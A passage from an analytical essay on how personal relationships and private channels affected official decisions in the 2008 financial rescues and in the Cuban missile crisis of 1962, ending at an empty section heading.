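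It is less clear whether the law also prevented an American rescue. *This Time Is Different?* states that the Fed could not legally give Lehman the money. The FCIC concluded that the government had financial, political, practical and philosophical reasons for refusing. Bernanke told the commission that a loan would have cost taxpayers tens of billions of dollars without saving the firm. He had apparently not ruled out every kind of loan, since he had stayed in Washington to be ready to use the emergency powers. Neither account attributes Lehman's failure to Paulson, Bernanke and Geithner being slow to agree.

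### The sale of Wachovia

Two weeks later, Wachovia, the fourth-largest banking organization in the United States, began to run out of cash. The FDIC's *Use of Systemic Risk Exceptions for Individual Institutions during the Financial Crisis* reports that depositors withdrew about $5.7 billion on Friday, September 26. By that evening, Wachovia had told its regulator that without a rescue it could not make the payments due to creditors on Monday morning, and had named Citigroup and Wells Fargo as possible buyers.

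Wachovia's chief executive, Robert Steel, had still been an undersecretary at Paulson's Treasury that spring. But Bair led the rescue, in "stark contrast" to later ones led by the Treasury and the Fed, according to American Banker's *Wachovia's End*. Steel (2010) told the FCIC that Bair called to say that neither buyer could complete a deal without government help, and that the FDIC was prepared to provide it. The Associated Press reported from the hearing that the FDIC had decided against aid, but that is hard to reconcile with Steel's written statement and with what the agency did next.

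The law normally required the FDIC to handle a failing bank in the way that cost its insurance fund least. Helping a buyer while also protecting Wachovia's shareholders required a "systemic risk exception", which Congress had created in 1991 and nobody had ever used. Two-thirds of the FDIC's board and two-thirds of the Fed's board had to recommend it, and the Treasury secretary had to approve it after consulting the president.

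Wells Fargo first considered buying Wachovia without aid, but on Sunday morning it asked the FDIC to share losses on up to $127.3 billion of assets. The FDIC expected this to cost between $5.6 billion and $7.2 billion. Citigroup wanted protection on $312 billion of assets but offered to bear the first $42 billion of losses itself, so the FDIC expected to pay nothing. On Monday, September 29, both boards and Paulson approved the exception, and the FDIC announced the sale to Citigroup.

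The Wachovia agreement took about as long as the failed attempt to save Lehman, even though it required the consent of Bair, an outsider, and the use of an untested power. This is evidence against the idea that Bair's distance slowed decisions. But because Wachovia owned insured banks, the FDIC could legally share a buyer's losses, which no agency could do in the same way for Lehman. Officials had also just seen the consequences of a large firm's failure.

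The haste weakened the deal, because Citigroup and Wachovia had no time to sign a final purchase agreement and signed only a short promise of exclusivity. On Tuesday the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which is part of the Treasury, eased the rules on how a bank could use an acquired bank's losses to reduce its taxes. On Thursday evening, October 2, Wells Fargo offered to buy all of Wachovia without FDIC help for about $7 a share, compared with Citigroup's $1. Wachovia's board accepted that night.

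The tax change helped make Wells Fargo's bid for Wachovia possible, according to American Banker's *FCIC Challenges Official View of Wachovia's Downfall, Aftermath*. The Treasury's inspector general found no basis for the charge that officials had timed the change to help a particular deal. If that is right, one part of the Treasury accidentally helped undo the sale to Citigroup, which the Treasury secretary had approved the day before. Wells Fargo's purchase was better for Wachovia's shareholders and less risky for the FDIC, but it did not result from personal relationships. On October 3, the day Wells Fargo announced the purchase, a column in The Washington Times (2008) was still praising Bair for the sale to Citigroup.

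### The guarantee of bank debt

By early October banks had almost stopped lending to one another, and European governments were guaranteeing their own banks' debts. On October 10 the finance ministers of the Group of Seven, the largest advanced economies, promised to get credit moving again. American officials had to decide who would guarantee American banks' debts. They thought Congress would not approve more money and that the Fed had no authority to guarantee bank debt directly. As the FDIC's *The Temporary Liquidity Guarantee Program* explains, the only remaining option was another systemic risk exception.

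Bair had far more influence than her place outside the group would suggest. Four of the FDIC board's five members had to agree to the plan, so she needed only one other member to block it.

*The Temporary Liquidity Guarantee Program* (Krimminger, 2018) describes how the Treasury and the Fed bargained with the FDIC. They first asked it to guarantee all the liabilities of banks and their parent holding companies. The FDIC offered to cover only new, senior, unsecured debt issued by the insured banks. When the Treasury and the Fed replied that this was too little, the FDIC agreed to include holding companies and, case by case, other affiliates. The guarantee still excluded existing debt, and banks had to pay a fee.

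The officials debated for about ten days, mostly over the weekend of October 11 and 12. They agreed on a plan by Monday, October 13. The FDIC's board approved it unanimously that day, and the officials announced it on Tuesday.

Krimminger recalls "misunderstandings and raised voices," which supports the view that Bair's distance slowed the negotiations. But much of the argument took place while markets were closed, so better relations might have shortened the talks without bringing the announcement forward by much. Even if Bair and Geithner had been close friends, the FDIC would have had to decide whether it could legally cover the whole industry at once, because the 1991 law referred to "an insured depository institution" in the singular. In *Federal Deposit Insurance Act* (2010), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, questioned whether the law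 allowed this.

One of the FDIC's own ideas was more clearly delayed. Several weeks earlier, the agency had proposed an unlimited guarantee for transaction accounts, which businesses use for payrolls. Other policymakers rejected it for fear of encouraging banks to take risks, then accepted it in October as part of the same package. Bair might have persuaded them sooner if she had been closer to them, but their objection was a standard one, and the panic had become much worse by then.

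### Whether Bair's scrutiny improved the terms

Krimminger argues that the agencies' separate perspectives "usually yielded a superior result." He was Bair's adviser at the time, so he had reason to hold this view. The FDIC's history draws on the memoirs of Bair, Geithner and Bernanke for this debate but sets out the competing arguments without attributing them to anyone. For instance, it mentions an early proposal for creditors to lose 10 percent on their bonds if the issuer defaulted, which many policymakers thought would undercut the purpose of the guarantee.

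Some of the terms do support Krimminger. Guaranteeing existing debt would have exposed the FDIC to far larger losses and rewarded investors who had already accepted the risk. The Treasury and the Fed also worried about leaving out General Electric's finance arm, which was not a bank. The FDIC let it in after General Electric promised to cover any loss, and it became the second-largest user of the program. At its height the program guaranteed almost $350 billion of debt, and the fees for the debt and deposit guarantees together far exceeded the losses.

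The FDIC at first charged 0.75 percent a year for the guarantee, a fee it set in consultation with the Treasury and the Fed. Acharya and Sundaram, whose study the FDIC summarizes, estimated a fair price at about 2.55 percent. Levy and Zaghini found that six large borrowers saved almost $20 billion over the life of their bonds, far more than they paid for the guarantee. Bair's independence may have limited the guarantee's scope, but banks still received a large subsidy.

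The most damaging delay came after the agencies had agreed. The FDIC's first rule treated bondholders much like depositors, promising to pay them only once a bank had failed or its holding company had filed for bankruptcy. Bond investors expected the guarantee to pay as soon as a borrower missed a payment. The rating agency Standard & Poor's warned that it could not give the debt the government's top rating on those terms. In late November, the trade publication Euroweek wrote that the program had been "on the brink of collapse" at the start of the month. The FDIC corrected the rule on November 21, more than five weeks after the program's announcement, and large banks issued $17 billion of guaranteed debt before the end of the month.

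This may be the best evidence that distance did harm. The New York Fed dealt with debt markets every day, and an FDIC official with a friend there might have learned of the problem over the phone in October. But nothing in the FDIC's or Krimminger's account suggests that anyone at the New York Fed had spotted the flaw. The FDIC could also have found the fix without a friend there, since Britain's guarantee already promised payment as soon as a bank defaulted.

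## Favoritism, groupthink and lost legitimacy in the 2008 rescues

The New York Fed's daily contact with Wall Street might have helped the FDIC avoid its mistake over the bond guarantee, but it also meant that Geithner knew some bankers much better than others. Close relationships can leave outsiders worse off, as may have happened when the Fed refused India a swap line or when close-knit neighborhoods shut out strangers after a disaster. In November 2008, President-elect Barack Obama chose Geithner to succeed Paulson as Treasury secretary, and the stock market's reaction suggested how much investors thought knowing him was worth.

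### The value of knowing Geithner

News of the choice leaked at about 3 p.m. on Friday, November 21, an hour before the stock market closed, and Obama announced it on Monday morning. Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2016), in *The value of connections in turbulent times*, examined how the shares of 603 banks and other financial firms reacted. They measured each firm's connection to Geithner in three ways:

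- the number of times its executives appeared in his New York Fed calendar from January 2007 to January 2009
- personal links, mostly through the boards of nonprofit organizations and business groups
- whether it had its headquarters in New York City

Citigroup had the most connections, with 34 calendar entries and nine personal links.

Share prices were swinging wildly that autumn, so a rise in a bank's shares after the news means little by itself. An abnormal return is the part of a share's return that the movement of the whole market does not explain:

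AR = R − (α + β × M)

Here R is the share's return on a given day and M is the market's. Based on the share's past behavior, β is how strongly it usually moves with the market, and α is its usual return on a day when the market doesn't move. Suppose a bank has an α of 0 and a β of 1.5. If the market rises 6 percent in a day, the bank's shares should rise 9 percent. If they rise 13 percent, the abnormal return is 4 percent. The next day the market falls 2 percent, so the shares should fall 3 percent, but they fall only 1 percent. The abnormal return that day is 2 percent, which brings the cumulative total to 6 percent.

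For a stricter test, Acemoglu and colleagues compared each connected firm with a mix of unconnected firms instead of the market. The shares in each mix, taken together, had moved like the connected firm's own over 250 earlier trading days. The table gives the average gain over these matches for firms in Geithner's calendar.

| Firms | Last hour of November 21 | Through November 24 | Through December 8 |
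|---|---|---|---|
| All with meetings | 0.5% (not significant) | 6.0% | 12.4% |
| More than two meetings | 1.1% (not significant) | 15.3% | 16.9% (weakly significant) |
| One or two meetings | 0.0% (not significant) | 3.4% (weakly significant) | 11.0% |

The researchers drew 5,000 random groups of unconnected firms to see how often chance would produce such gains. By November 24, 95 percent of these groups had results between −6.8 and 3.6 percent, so a gain of 6 percent would be unusual.

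### Citigroup's rescue and other complications

On Sunday, November 23, between the leak and the announcement, the government rescued Citigroup with $20 billion of capital and guarantees on $306 billion of troubled assets. The rescue alone might have lifted similar banks' shares on Monday, so Acemoglu and colleagues looked separately at the last hour of Friday's trading. For the longer periods, they excluded the tenth of firms whose shares had moved most closely with Citigroup's since Lehman's failure. This removed the country's largest banks and left only 12 firms with calendar meetings. The researchers also checked the similar rescue of Bank of America in January 2009 and found no significant gain for connected firms.

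These precautions help, but the Citigroup rescue could have affected every part of the period except Friday's last hour, and the matched estimate for that hour is close to zero. An hour may have been too short for investors to react fully, especially to a leak. A regression using the number of meetings did find a small gain of about 0.3 percent per meeting in that hour.

In a May 2013 draft with the same title, Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2013) put the ten-day gain at about 15 percent instead of 12. The draft left out Citigroup and other very large banks, while later versions left out the firms whose shares moved most closely with Citigroup's. The change of sample, the method, or both may explain the lower figure. In the published article, the average abnormal returns of firms with and without meetings still differ by 15.7 percentage points before matching and by 12.4 after it.

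With 12 firms, one or two can strongly affect the average. Excluding the private equity firm Blackstone weakens the regression result for November 24, but not the matched result. In a regression based on medians, which extreme cases affect less, the gain by that date is no longer significant.

It is also unclear how many of the connections came before the crisis. By 2008, Geithner may have been meeting certain executives because their firms were in trouble. When the researchers counted only meetings in 2007, six connected firms remained. These firms had a matched gain of 5.3 percent by November 24, which was only weakly significant. Some of the 2007 meetings may also have been about the crisis, which began in August of that year.

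Other tests make it less likely that connected firms simply did well whenever the government helped banks. These firms had no significant advantage when the Fed supported the sale of Bear Stearns or when the government rescued the insurer AIG in September 2008. When President George W. Bush nominated Paulson in 2006, before the crisis, Goldman Sachs shares fell slightly more than the market.

Geithner's confirmation trouble also made it possible to test whether connected firms lost value when his appointment was in doubt. On January 13, 2009, after the market closed, a Senate committee disclosed that he had failed to pay more than $34,000 in taxes while working for the IMF. Over the next four trading days, the stocks of firms with calendar meetings returned 7.9 percentage points less than those of other firms. They recovered some ground on January 21, when The Wall Street Journal predicted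 that the Senate would confirm him. This is consistent with investors valuing the connections, but the pattern is weaker in abnormal returns, and many of the regression estimates are not significant.

### Expected favors and actual favors

Share prices show what investors expected, and investors can be wrong. Fortune's *Move over “too big.” There’s a new knock on the mega banks* (2013) made this objection, noting that Wells Fargo, one of the biggest winners from the crisis, had gained much less on Geithner's appointment than Citigroup, which was still struggling five years later. Geithner had also helped AIG, though the researchers found no ties between them. The researchers replied that rescuing AIG indirectly rescued the big banks it owed money to.

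Evidence that Geithner favored his acquaintances would have to come from his decisions or their results. Acemoglu and colleagues found no significant effect of firms' connections to him on their profitability or market value in 2009 and 2010. They suggest that investors may have valued the connections as protection against a worse collapse that never came, but the result is equally consistent with investors having overestimated what Geithner would do for people he knew.

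The most direct testimony comes from Bair, who wrote that Geithner stopped communicating with Citigroup after his nomination leaked but "continued to advocate strongly for Citi in our internal discussions," as Acemoglu and colleagues noted in their draft. She often opposed him, however, and he could have believed that Citigroup's failure would be a disaster, whoever ran it. In February 2009, when Geithner was Treasury secretary, Citigroup's shares fell on the terms of another rescue. In their November 2013 working paper, Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues took the fall to mean that investors had expected even more generous treatment.

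The researchers reject corruption as an explanation. Geithner had never run for office, so he needed no campaign money, and he could already have taken a lucrative private job. They also consider "cultural capture", in which officials who spend years among bankers come to think like them. This might have made Geithner generous to large banks in general, but it would not explain why connected firms gained more than unconnected firms of similar size.

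The researchers think investors expected the Treasury secretary to rely on a small circle of advisers. In a crisis, a Treasury secretary has to act quickly and with little oversight, and officials "know and trust a limited number of people," as the researchers wrote on the economics site VoxEU. One of them, Kwak (2016), argues in *The Value of Connections in 2008* that a meeting or a returned phone call is worth more when an official has more discretion, even if he has no wish to help his friends. Frank Jordan described the same benefit after the San Francisco earthquake, but here it may have gone to private firms and hurt their competitors.

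Geithner's later conduct fits this reading. Almost all his key staff had known him before, and most came from Wall Street. Lewis Alexander came from Citigroup, and Matt Kabaker, who had worked at Blackstone, joined through an introduction from one of Geithner's friends. According to Kwak, the Associated Press found that as Treasury secretary Geithner spoke to a few bank executives more often than to the two committee chairmen whose support he needed for his reforms. He also spoke to those executives far more often than to Bank of America, which was as large as their banks and as deeply in debt to the government. These contacts show who had his attention, but not whether he would have decided differently without them.

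### Groupthink

A small circle can also make worse decisions because its members agree too easily. The psychologist Irving Janis called this groupthink in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972). He said it occurs when members of a close-knit group want unanimity so much that they stop weighing the alternatives realistically. They may keep their doubts to themselves, pressure those who speak up, and show contempt for outsiders. Janis thought groupthink was most likely when a cohesive group was under stress, cut off from outside advice, and led by someone who made his own preference known. His best-known example was the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961.

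Groupthink theory has held up only in part. *A Laboratory Test of Some Implications of Janis's Groupthink Hypothesis* (Flowers, 1977) found that groups considered fewer solutions when the leader pushed his own, but that groups of acquaintances did no worse than groups of strangers. *Assessing Political Group Dynamics* (Tetlock et al., 1992) had raters score accounts of historical decisions and found that poor procedures and leadership predicted the symptoms of groupthink, while cohesion and stress did not. *Group Cohesiveness and Quality of Decision Making* (Mullen et al., 1994) pooled earlier experiments and found that cohesion based on liking went with worse decisions, while cohesion based on commitment to the task went with better ones. Friendship alone is therefore not a reliable warning sign, though the way a group of friends runs its meetings may be.

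The 2008 record fits the theory of groupthink poorly. Paulson, Bernanke and Geithner were a small group under great stress, and their failure to plan for a British refusal over Lehman could suggest that they ignored bad news. But they also told the bankers to prepare for Lehman's bankruptcy, which a group sure of success would probably not have done. Bair objected loudly to the bank debt guarantee and won several changes. A stronger case for groupthink would need evidence that one of the three suppressed doubts, and memoirs written afterwards are unlikely to settle whether any of them did.

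### Distrust in Congress

On September 18, 2008, Paulson and Bernanke warned congressional leaders that the financial system might be days from collapse. Two days later the Treasury published a proposal for what became the $700 billion Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP). Acemoglu and colleagues note that the proposal was only three pages long and included no independent oversight. The House rejected the first bill on September 29, and the stock market fell almost 9 percent that day. A revised version became law on October 3. Distrust of a plan written by a few officials may have contributed to the delay, but many legislators would have opposed a bank rescue no matter who wrote it.

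The Treasury had wide discretion over which banks received capital, and it explained little about how it chose. National City sold itself to a competitor, PNC, after learning that its application might fail. The Treasury also gave banks generous terms. The shares that the government could buy under its 25 largest investments were worth $13.8 billion, but would have been worth $130.8 billion on the terms the investor Warren Buffett got from Goldman Sachs. The terms were generous partly because the Treasury wanted many banks to take part, so that accepting money would not mark any of them as weak.

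Open-meeting law did little to expose how officials reached such decisions. The Government in the Sunshine Act of 1976 generally requires federal agencies headed by boards to meet in public, but only when enough members take part to act for the agency. The Treasury has a single head, so the law does not cover it. The September 9 call about Lehman between Paulson, Bernanke, Geithner and Cox included only one member of the Fed's board and one member of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Even a full board may meet in private if publicity could endanger a bank.

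### Secret borrowers and the limits on emergency lending

The Fed also kept the names of most of its emergency borrowers secret. *This Time Is Different?* recounts that the Fed had lent to support Bear Stearns under section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, which allowed it to lend to almost anyone in "unusual and exigent circumstances." It used the same power for AIG and for several broad lending programs. In November 2008, the news company Bloomberg sued for records of the Fed's lending. The Fed released the names of borrowers from its emergency programs in December 2010, after Congress required it to. It released records of its ordinary lending to banks in March 2011, after Bloomberg won in court.

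By then Congress had passed the Dodd–Frank Act of 2010, which changed the Fed's emergency powers:

- The Fed can lend only through programs open to many borrowers, and cannot use them to save a single failing firm.
- It needs the Treasury secretary's approval for each program.
- It must report to congressional committees within a week of authorizing a loan or program.
- It must name the borrowers no later than a year after a program ends.

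The act also ordered the GAO to audit the emergency lending. The audit, published in July 2011, found that the Fed had taken steps to treat borrowers consistently, but had not always documented why it restricted some firms' access. The regional Reserve Banks, mainly the New York Fed, had also awarded most of their contracts for outside help, including eight of the ten largest, without competition, chiefly because of the urgency. The audit did not establish that friends had received favors, but the missing records made it harder for the Fed to disprove favoritism.

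Fed officials defended the secrecy by arguing that naming a borrower could start a run. This had happened recently in Britain. On September 13, 2007, the Bank of England announced emergency support for the mortgage lender Northern Rock, and depositors withdrew £1 billion the next day, according to *This Time Is Different?*. The danger was real, but it justifies secrecy only while a bank is vulnerable. No run followed the Fed's releases of 2010 and 2011. The argument also applies much less to the officials' own contacts. The New York Times published Geithner's calendar, which allowed Acemoglu and his colleagues to count his meetings. Publishing such a calendar afterwards reveals whom an official consulted, but not which banks are short of cash.

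## Private channels in the Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. They sent some of their messages through back channels, which are private lines of communication between governments that bypass the normal diplomatic route. A spy, a television reporter and President Kennedy's brother carried these messages.

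In *We may owe our lives to a back channel with Russia*, the biographer Evan Thomas (2017) credits one back channel with the first hint of a way out. The Christian Science Monitor's *Kushner flap* also says back channels helped defuse the crisis. The historian Philip Zelikow replied to Thomas in The American Interest that the record "offers more warnings than encouragement." Scholars can now read many of the cables and memoranda from both sides, which often show when a message left one capital and when it reached the other.

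### The thirteen days

President John F. Kennedy handled the crisis with a group of advisers known as the ExComm, which *Embassy Moscow* (Mullins, 2013) calls exceptionally close-knit. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume XI*, American officials delivered a letter at 6 p.m. on October 22 telling the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that they knew about the missiles. Kennedy spoke to the nation an hour later.

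| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 16 | The president and his advisers begin their secret debate about the missiles. |
| October 18 | Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, tells the president that Soviet weapons in Cuba are defensive. |
| October 22 | The president announces a naval blockade of Cuba, which he calls a quarantine. |
| October 23 | Two journalists meet the Soviet agent Georgi Bolshakov. That night Robert Kennedy visits the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. |
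| October 26 | The reporter John Scali has lunch with the KGB officer Aleksandr Feklisov. A private letter from Khrushchev hints at a deal. |
| October 27 | Khrushchev publicly demands that the United States remove its Jupiter nuclear missiles from Turkey. A missile brings down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba. Robert Kennedy meets Dobrynin again. |
| October 28 | Khrushchev announces on the radio that he will withdraw the missiles. |

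### Robert Kennedy and Georgi Bolshakov

Bolshakov was a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, the GRU, who worked under cover in Washington. Frank Holeman, a reporter for the New York Daily News, befriended him in 1951, according to Steven Usdin's *Diplomatic Back Channels Were Once Seen as a Good Thing* (2018). When Bolshakov left in 1955, he introduced Holeman to another GRU officer. He resumed the friendship when he returned in 1959. In May 1961 Holeman introduced him to Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother. Bolshakov and Kennedy met more than 40 times over the next 15 months. Kennedy took no notes and left most of the meetings off his official calendar.

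The relationship was about 17 months old when the crisis began and had already produced one clear result. According to an editor's note to Dobrynin's *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the US Dobrynin* (1962), Bolshakov passed on a private appeal in Khrushchev's name in June 1962 for the United States to withdraw about 5,000 troops from Thailand. The president agreed. In *Memorandum From Attorney General Kennedy to President Kennedy*, Robert Kennedy (1962) cited the withdrawal as a sign of trust between the two leaders and said the response took 24 hours.

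Frequent meetings did not prevent misunderstandings. Robert Kennedy once told Bolshakov that American generals thought it possible to "probe" Soviet forces, and the word alarmed officials in Moscow, who could take it to mean a surprise attack. In August 1962 President Kennedy told Bolshakov that he had stopped American aircraft from inspecting Soviet ships bound for Cuba. Bolshakov flew home and briefed Khrushchev. Thomas writes that on October 5 Bolshakov assured Robert Kennedy that the Soviet Union would put only defensive weapons in Cuba. Less than two weeks later, American spy planes photographed the missiles.

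Thomas calls Bolshakov's assurance a lie, but Bolshakov may have repeated it without knowing it was false. Dobrynin had given Robert Kennedy a similar assurance in early September, and on October 23 he still maintained that, as far as he knew, there were no missiles in Cuba. In his report of that conversation, *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the USA Dobrynin to the USSR MFA* (1962), Dobrynin wrote that he had asked why the president had not used their confidential channels before announcing a blockade. Kennedy replied that there would have been no point if even the ambassador did not know what his government had sent to Cuba. Bolshakov's channel had the same limitation, however sincere his friendship may have been.

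The false assurances also hurt the president politically. He had repeated them to the public while some Republican senators accused him of ignoring the danger. In his October 25 letter to Khrushchev, reproduced in HistoryCentral's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1962), he complained that Soviet representatives had given "the most explicit assurances" both publicly and privately. Robert Kennedy told Dobrynin that his brother felt deceived and that his brother's personal relationship with Khrushchev had suffered heavily.

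Bolshakov's usefulness ended soon afterwards. On November 5 the Washington Post published a column by Joseph Alsop about how the Soviet Union had used him to deceive the president. The column did not name Bolshakov, but it included details that no one in Washington except Robert Kennedy knew. Dobrynin (1962), in *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to USSR Foreign Ministry*, therefore concluded that Robert Kennedy had approved or even ordered it. According to Dobrynin, Bolshakov and Robert Kennedy, who were friends, had met only once since Bolshakov returned from his summer vacation.

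### The offer of October 23

During the crisis Robert Kennedy approached Bolshakov through Holeman and Charles Bartlett, a columnist and close friend of the president. Both apparently suggested a trade. Bolshakov reported to Moscow that Robert Kennedy "and his circle" thought it possible to discuss removing American missile bases from Turkey and Italy in exchange for the removal of the Soviet bases in Cuba. Thomas regards the trade described in this cable as the deal that ended the crisis, and concludes that the Kennedys' liking for back channels proved "useful, and possibly essential."

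Zelikow argues that the president had apparently not authorized the offer. On October 22 he had told Secretary of State Dean Rusk that he would negotiate about the Jupiters in Turkey only after the Soviets agreed to withdraw their missiles from Cuba. On the evening of October 23, Robert Kennedy told his brother about the contacts with Bolshakov in a conversation the White House secretly recorded, but did not mention a trade. He did not raise one with Dobrynin that night either. Zelikow acknowledges that Robert Kennedy may have explained a two-stage plan that the journalists garbled or Bolshakov misunderstood.

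The offer may have done harm. On October 25 Khrushchev told the Presidium, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, that he was ready to dismantle the missiles in exchange for a commitment not to touch Cuba, according to the notes in the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Presidium Protocol 61* (1962). On October 27 he publicly added a demand that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey. Zelikow thinks that Bolshakov's report, along with a newspaper column by Walter Lippmann that proposed the same trade, probably played a major part in this change.

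American officials had thought a settlement was near, but now they feared that Khrushchev was preparing for long negotiations while his crews finished the missile sites. Because the demand was public, the Turkish government was also sure to reject it at once. Zelikow considers this one reason October 27 became so dangerous.

The Soviet notes give only limited support to his explanation. *Presidium Protocol 62* (1962), in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, records that at the October 27 meeting Khrushchev judged that the Americans would probably not invade after all. If he could also get rid of the bases "in Turkey and Pakistan," he said, the Soviet Union would come out victorious. He may have demanded more simply because he was less afraid. Bolshakov's cable had named Turkey and Italy, not Pakistan, and the notes do not mention the cable, though they are brief and may have omitted it. The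 unauthorized offer may well have encouraged Khrushchev, but he could have thought of the Jupiters without it.

### John Scali and Aleksandr Feklisov

Scali, a correspondent for ABC News, had been having occasional lunches with Feklisov for more than a year. Feklisov was the KGB's station chief in Washington and used the name Fomin. He told Scali that he wanted to practice his English. Scali informed the FBI, which asked him to accept the invitations and debriefed him after every lunch. Their tie was weak, and both men used it to gather information.

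At lunch on October 26, by Scali's account, Feklisov proposed that the Soviet Union dismantle its bases under United Nations supervision, that Fidel Castro promise never to accept offensive weapons, and that the United States pledge not to invade Cuba. Scali hurried to the State Department, where Rusk regarded the proposal as the first concrete Soviet offer. Khrushchev's private letter, which arrived late that afternoon, promised only that Soviet ships would bring no more weapons. Read with Scali's report, however, it looked like an offer to remove the missiles. On Rusk's instructions, Scali told Feklisov that evening that the administration saw "real possibilities" in the proposal. Feklisov repeatedly asked him to confirm that he spoke for the White House.

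Fursenko and Naftali (1995), in *Using KGB Documents*, compared this story with Feklisov's cables in the Russian intelligence archives. They found strong signs that Moscow had not initiated the proposal. Feklisov had to explain to his superiors who Scali was, which he would not have needed to do if they had chosen Scali as a go-between. In Feklisov's version, it was Scali who feared war and wondered aloud whether Castro might give up the missiles in return for an American guarantee. Fursenko and Naftali could not establish who spoke first. They think the two men may have revived a formula that U Thant, the head of the United Nations, had been suggesting since October 24.

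They also traced the cable's progress:

1. Feklisov sent it at about midnight, some four hours after his evening meeting with Scali.
2. It reached KGB headquarters at 2:20 p.m. Moscow time on October 27, nearly a day after Khrushchev had sent his private letter.
3. Staff took about an hour to decipher and summarize it.
4. It then lay in the KGB chairman's office for another four hours before he forwarded it to the Foreign Ministry.

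By then Khrushchev had already sent his demand about Turkey. Feklisov's report on a third meeting reached the Foreign Ministry on October 28, an hour after Khrushchev had publicly accepted the American terms. Usdin blames part of the delay on Dobrynin, who Usdin says prevented Feklisov from cabling Khrushchev. Dobrynin denied this at a conference in 1994, saying that a KGB officer did not need an ambassador's signature.

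Fursenko and Naftali conclude that these meetings were a "sideshow" for the Kremlin. Usdin adds that there is no evidence Khrushchev ever read the cable. He may have heard about it, since the Presidium's notes for October 28 list a telegram from "the KGB station chief" among the day's business, but it appears in the notes after his decision to dismantle the missiles.

The effect in Washington was much greater. The president believed that Feklisov spoke for Khrushchev personally, and the ExComm discussed the proposal as an extension of Khrushchev's letter. Khrushchev knew nothing about the conversation, but he had described much the same bargain to the Presidium on October 25, so by luck it gave the Americans a roughly correct idea of his terms. Their mistake about Feklisov also made Khrushchev's demand about Turkey, the day after the conversation, look like a broken promise, and Scali went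 back to reprimand Feklisov for it.

### Robert Kennedy and Anatoly Dobrynin

Dobrynin was new to his post as ambassador, and he and Robert Kennedy were not friends. In a commentary reprinted by the National Security Archive, the political scientists Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein describe some of the two men's earlier meetings as shouting matches. On October 23 Kennedy told Dobrynin that he had come on his own initiative, although Kennedy's memorandum shows that the president had suggested what to say. Kennedy mostly complained about Soviet deceit. Dobrynin cabled Moscow that the visit had left "a somewhat strange impression."

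Their meeting on October 27 had much clearer authority. After a day of argument in the ExComm, the president called a few advisers into his office. Theodore Sorensen, his speechwriter, later recalled six people in the room, while McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, named nine. Rusk proposed an idea from Raymond Hare, the American ambassador to Turkey. The United States would make no bargain over the Jupiters, but it would privately tell the Soviets that the missiles would be leaving Turkey anyway. The historian Sheldon Stern, who listened to all the ExComm recordings, writes in History News Network's *The Cuban Missile Crisis and the Trollope Ploy Myth* that Robert Kennedy, who now had to deliver the message, had opposed a trade all day, as had the other advisers.

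Robert Kennedy saw Dobrynin alone at the Justice Department at 7:45 p.m. Dobrynin reported on the conversation that night in *Cable, Ambassador Dobrynin to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, Meeting with Robert Kennedy* (1962), and Kennedy did so three days later in *Memorandum for Dean Rusk on Meeting with Anatoly F. Dobrynin* (1962). In both accounts, Kennedy gravely warned that an American plane had been shot down, that pressure to fire back was growing, and that the president wanted an answer by the next day. If Khrushchev removed the missiles, the United States would promise not to invade Cuba.

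Dobrynin then asked about Turkey. By his account, Robert Kennedy said that the president saw no insurmountable difficulty, but needed four or five months and could say nothing in public, because a unilateral announcement would tear NATO apart. By Kennedy's account, he said there could be "no quid pro quo," but that with some time he was sure these matters could be resolved. Someone crossed out by hand the sentence in his account about resolving these matters.

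Later evidence favors Dobrynin. On October 29 he brought Kennedy a letter from Khrushchev setting out the arrangement, and Kennedy returned it the next day. According to Dobrynin, Kennedy confirmed the "understanding" but explained that such a letter could ruin his political career if it came out. Kennedy's own version, the National Security Archive's *Memorandum for the Secretary of State from the Attorney General* (1962), again denies any deal. But in 1989 Sorensen admitted that Kennedy's diary had been "very explicit" that the Jupiters were part of the deal. Sorensen had removed the passage when he edited the diary for publication as *Thirteen Days*.

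This weakens one of Zelikow's objections, that the message about the Jupiters was not quite a trade. The Americans avoided the word, but they promised to remove missiles the Soviets wanted gone if the Soviets kept quiet about it. He also classifies the meeting as a front channel, because the president and his advisers had agreed on the message and the recipient was the ambassador. But the meeting was private and went through the attorney general instead of the State Department, and Bolshakov had no part in it.

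The secrecy also did harm. The National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* (2022) recounts that the president misled his three living predecessors about how the crisis had ended. Bartlett then co-wrote a magazine article that accused Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, of wanting "a Munich" because he had favored trading bases. The president had secretly edited the draft. His former aides hid the truth about the Jupiters for more than 25 years, so the public believed that threats alone had made Khrushchev retreat.

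### Khrushchev's decision to withdraw

Lebow and Stein argue that combining a warning with a concession succeeded where threats alone might have failed. But the concession could have persuaded Khrushchev only if he knew about it before he made up his mind. Zelikow maintains that he did not, because Dobrynin's cable arrived after Khrushchev had told the Presidium that he was giving in.

The notes of that meeting, in the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Presidium Protocol 63* (1962), fit this order of events. The line "We agree to dismantle the missile installations" appears near the top, and Khrushchev then starts dictating a letter to the president. Dobrynin's message appears only in the continuation of the session. The notes give no times, so they do not prove exactly when anyone in the room learned of the message, but they make it unlikely that the promise about Turkey produced the decision.

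Still, Zelikow thinks the cable's warning of war strongly reinforced Khrushchev's decision and encouraged him to hurry. Khrushchev announced the decision by radio, and Dobrynin noted in *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the USA Dobrynin to USSR MFA* (1962) that his instructions arrived an hour and a half after the broadcast. Such delays helped persuade the two governments to set up a hotline in 1963.

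It is hard to tell how much those hours mattered. On October 29 the president told military commanders that he had decided on Saturday, October 27, to begin air strikes on Tuesday, October 30. If he meant it, Khrushchev's answer on Sunday came about two days before the strikes would have begun. A message that took several hours longer might still have arrived in time, unless another clash over Cuba had started the fighting earlier.

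### Llewellyn Thompson's prediction

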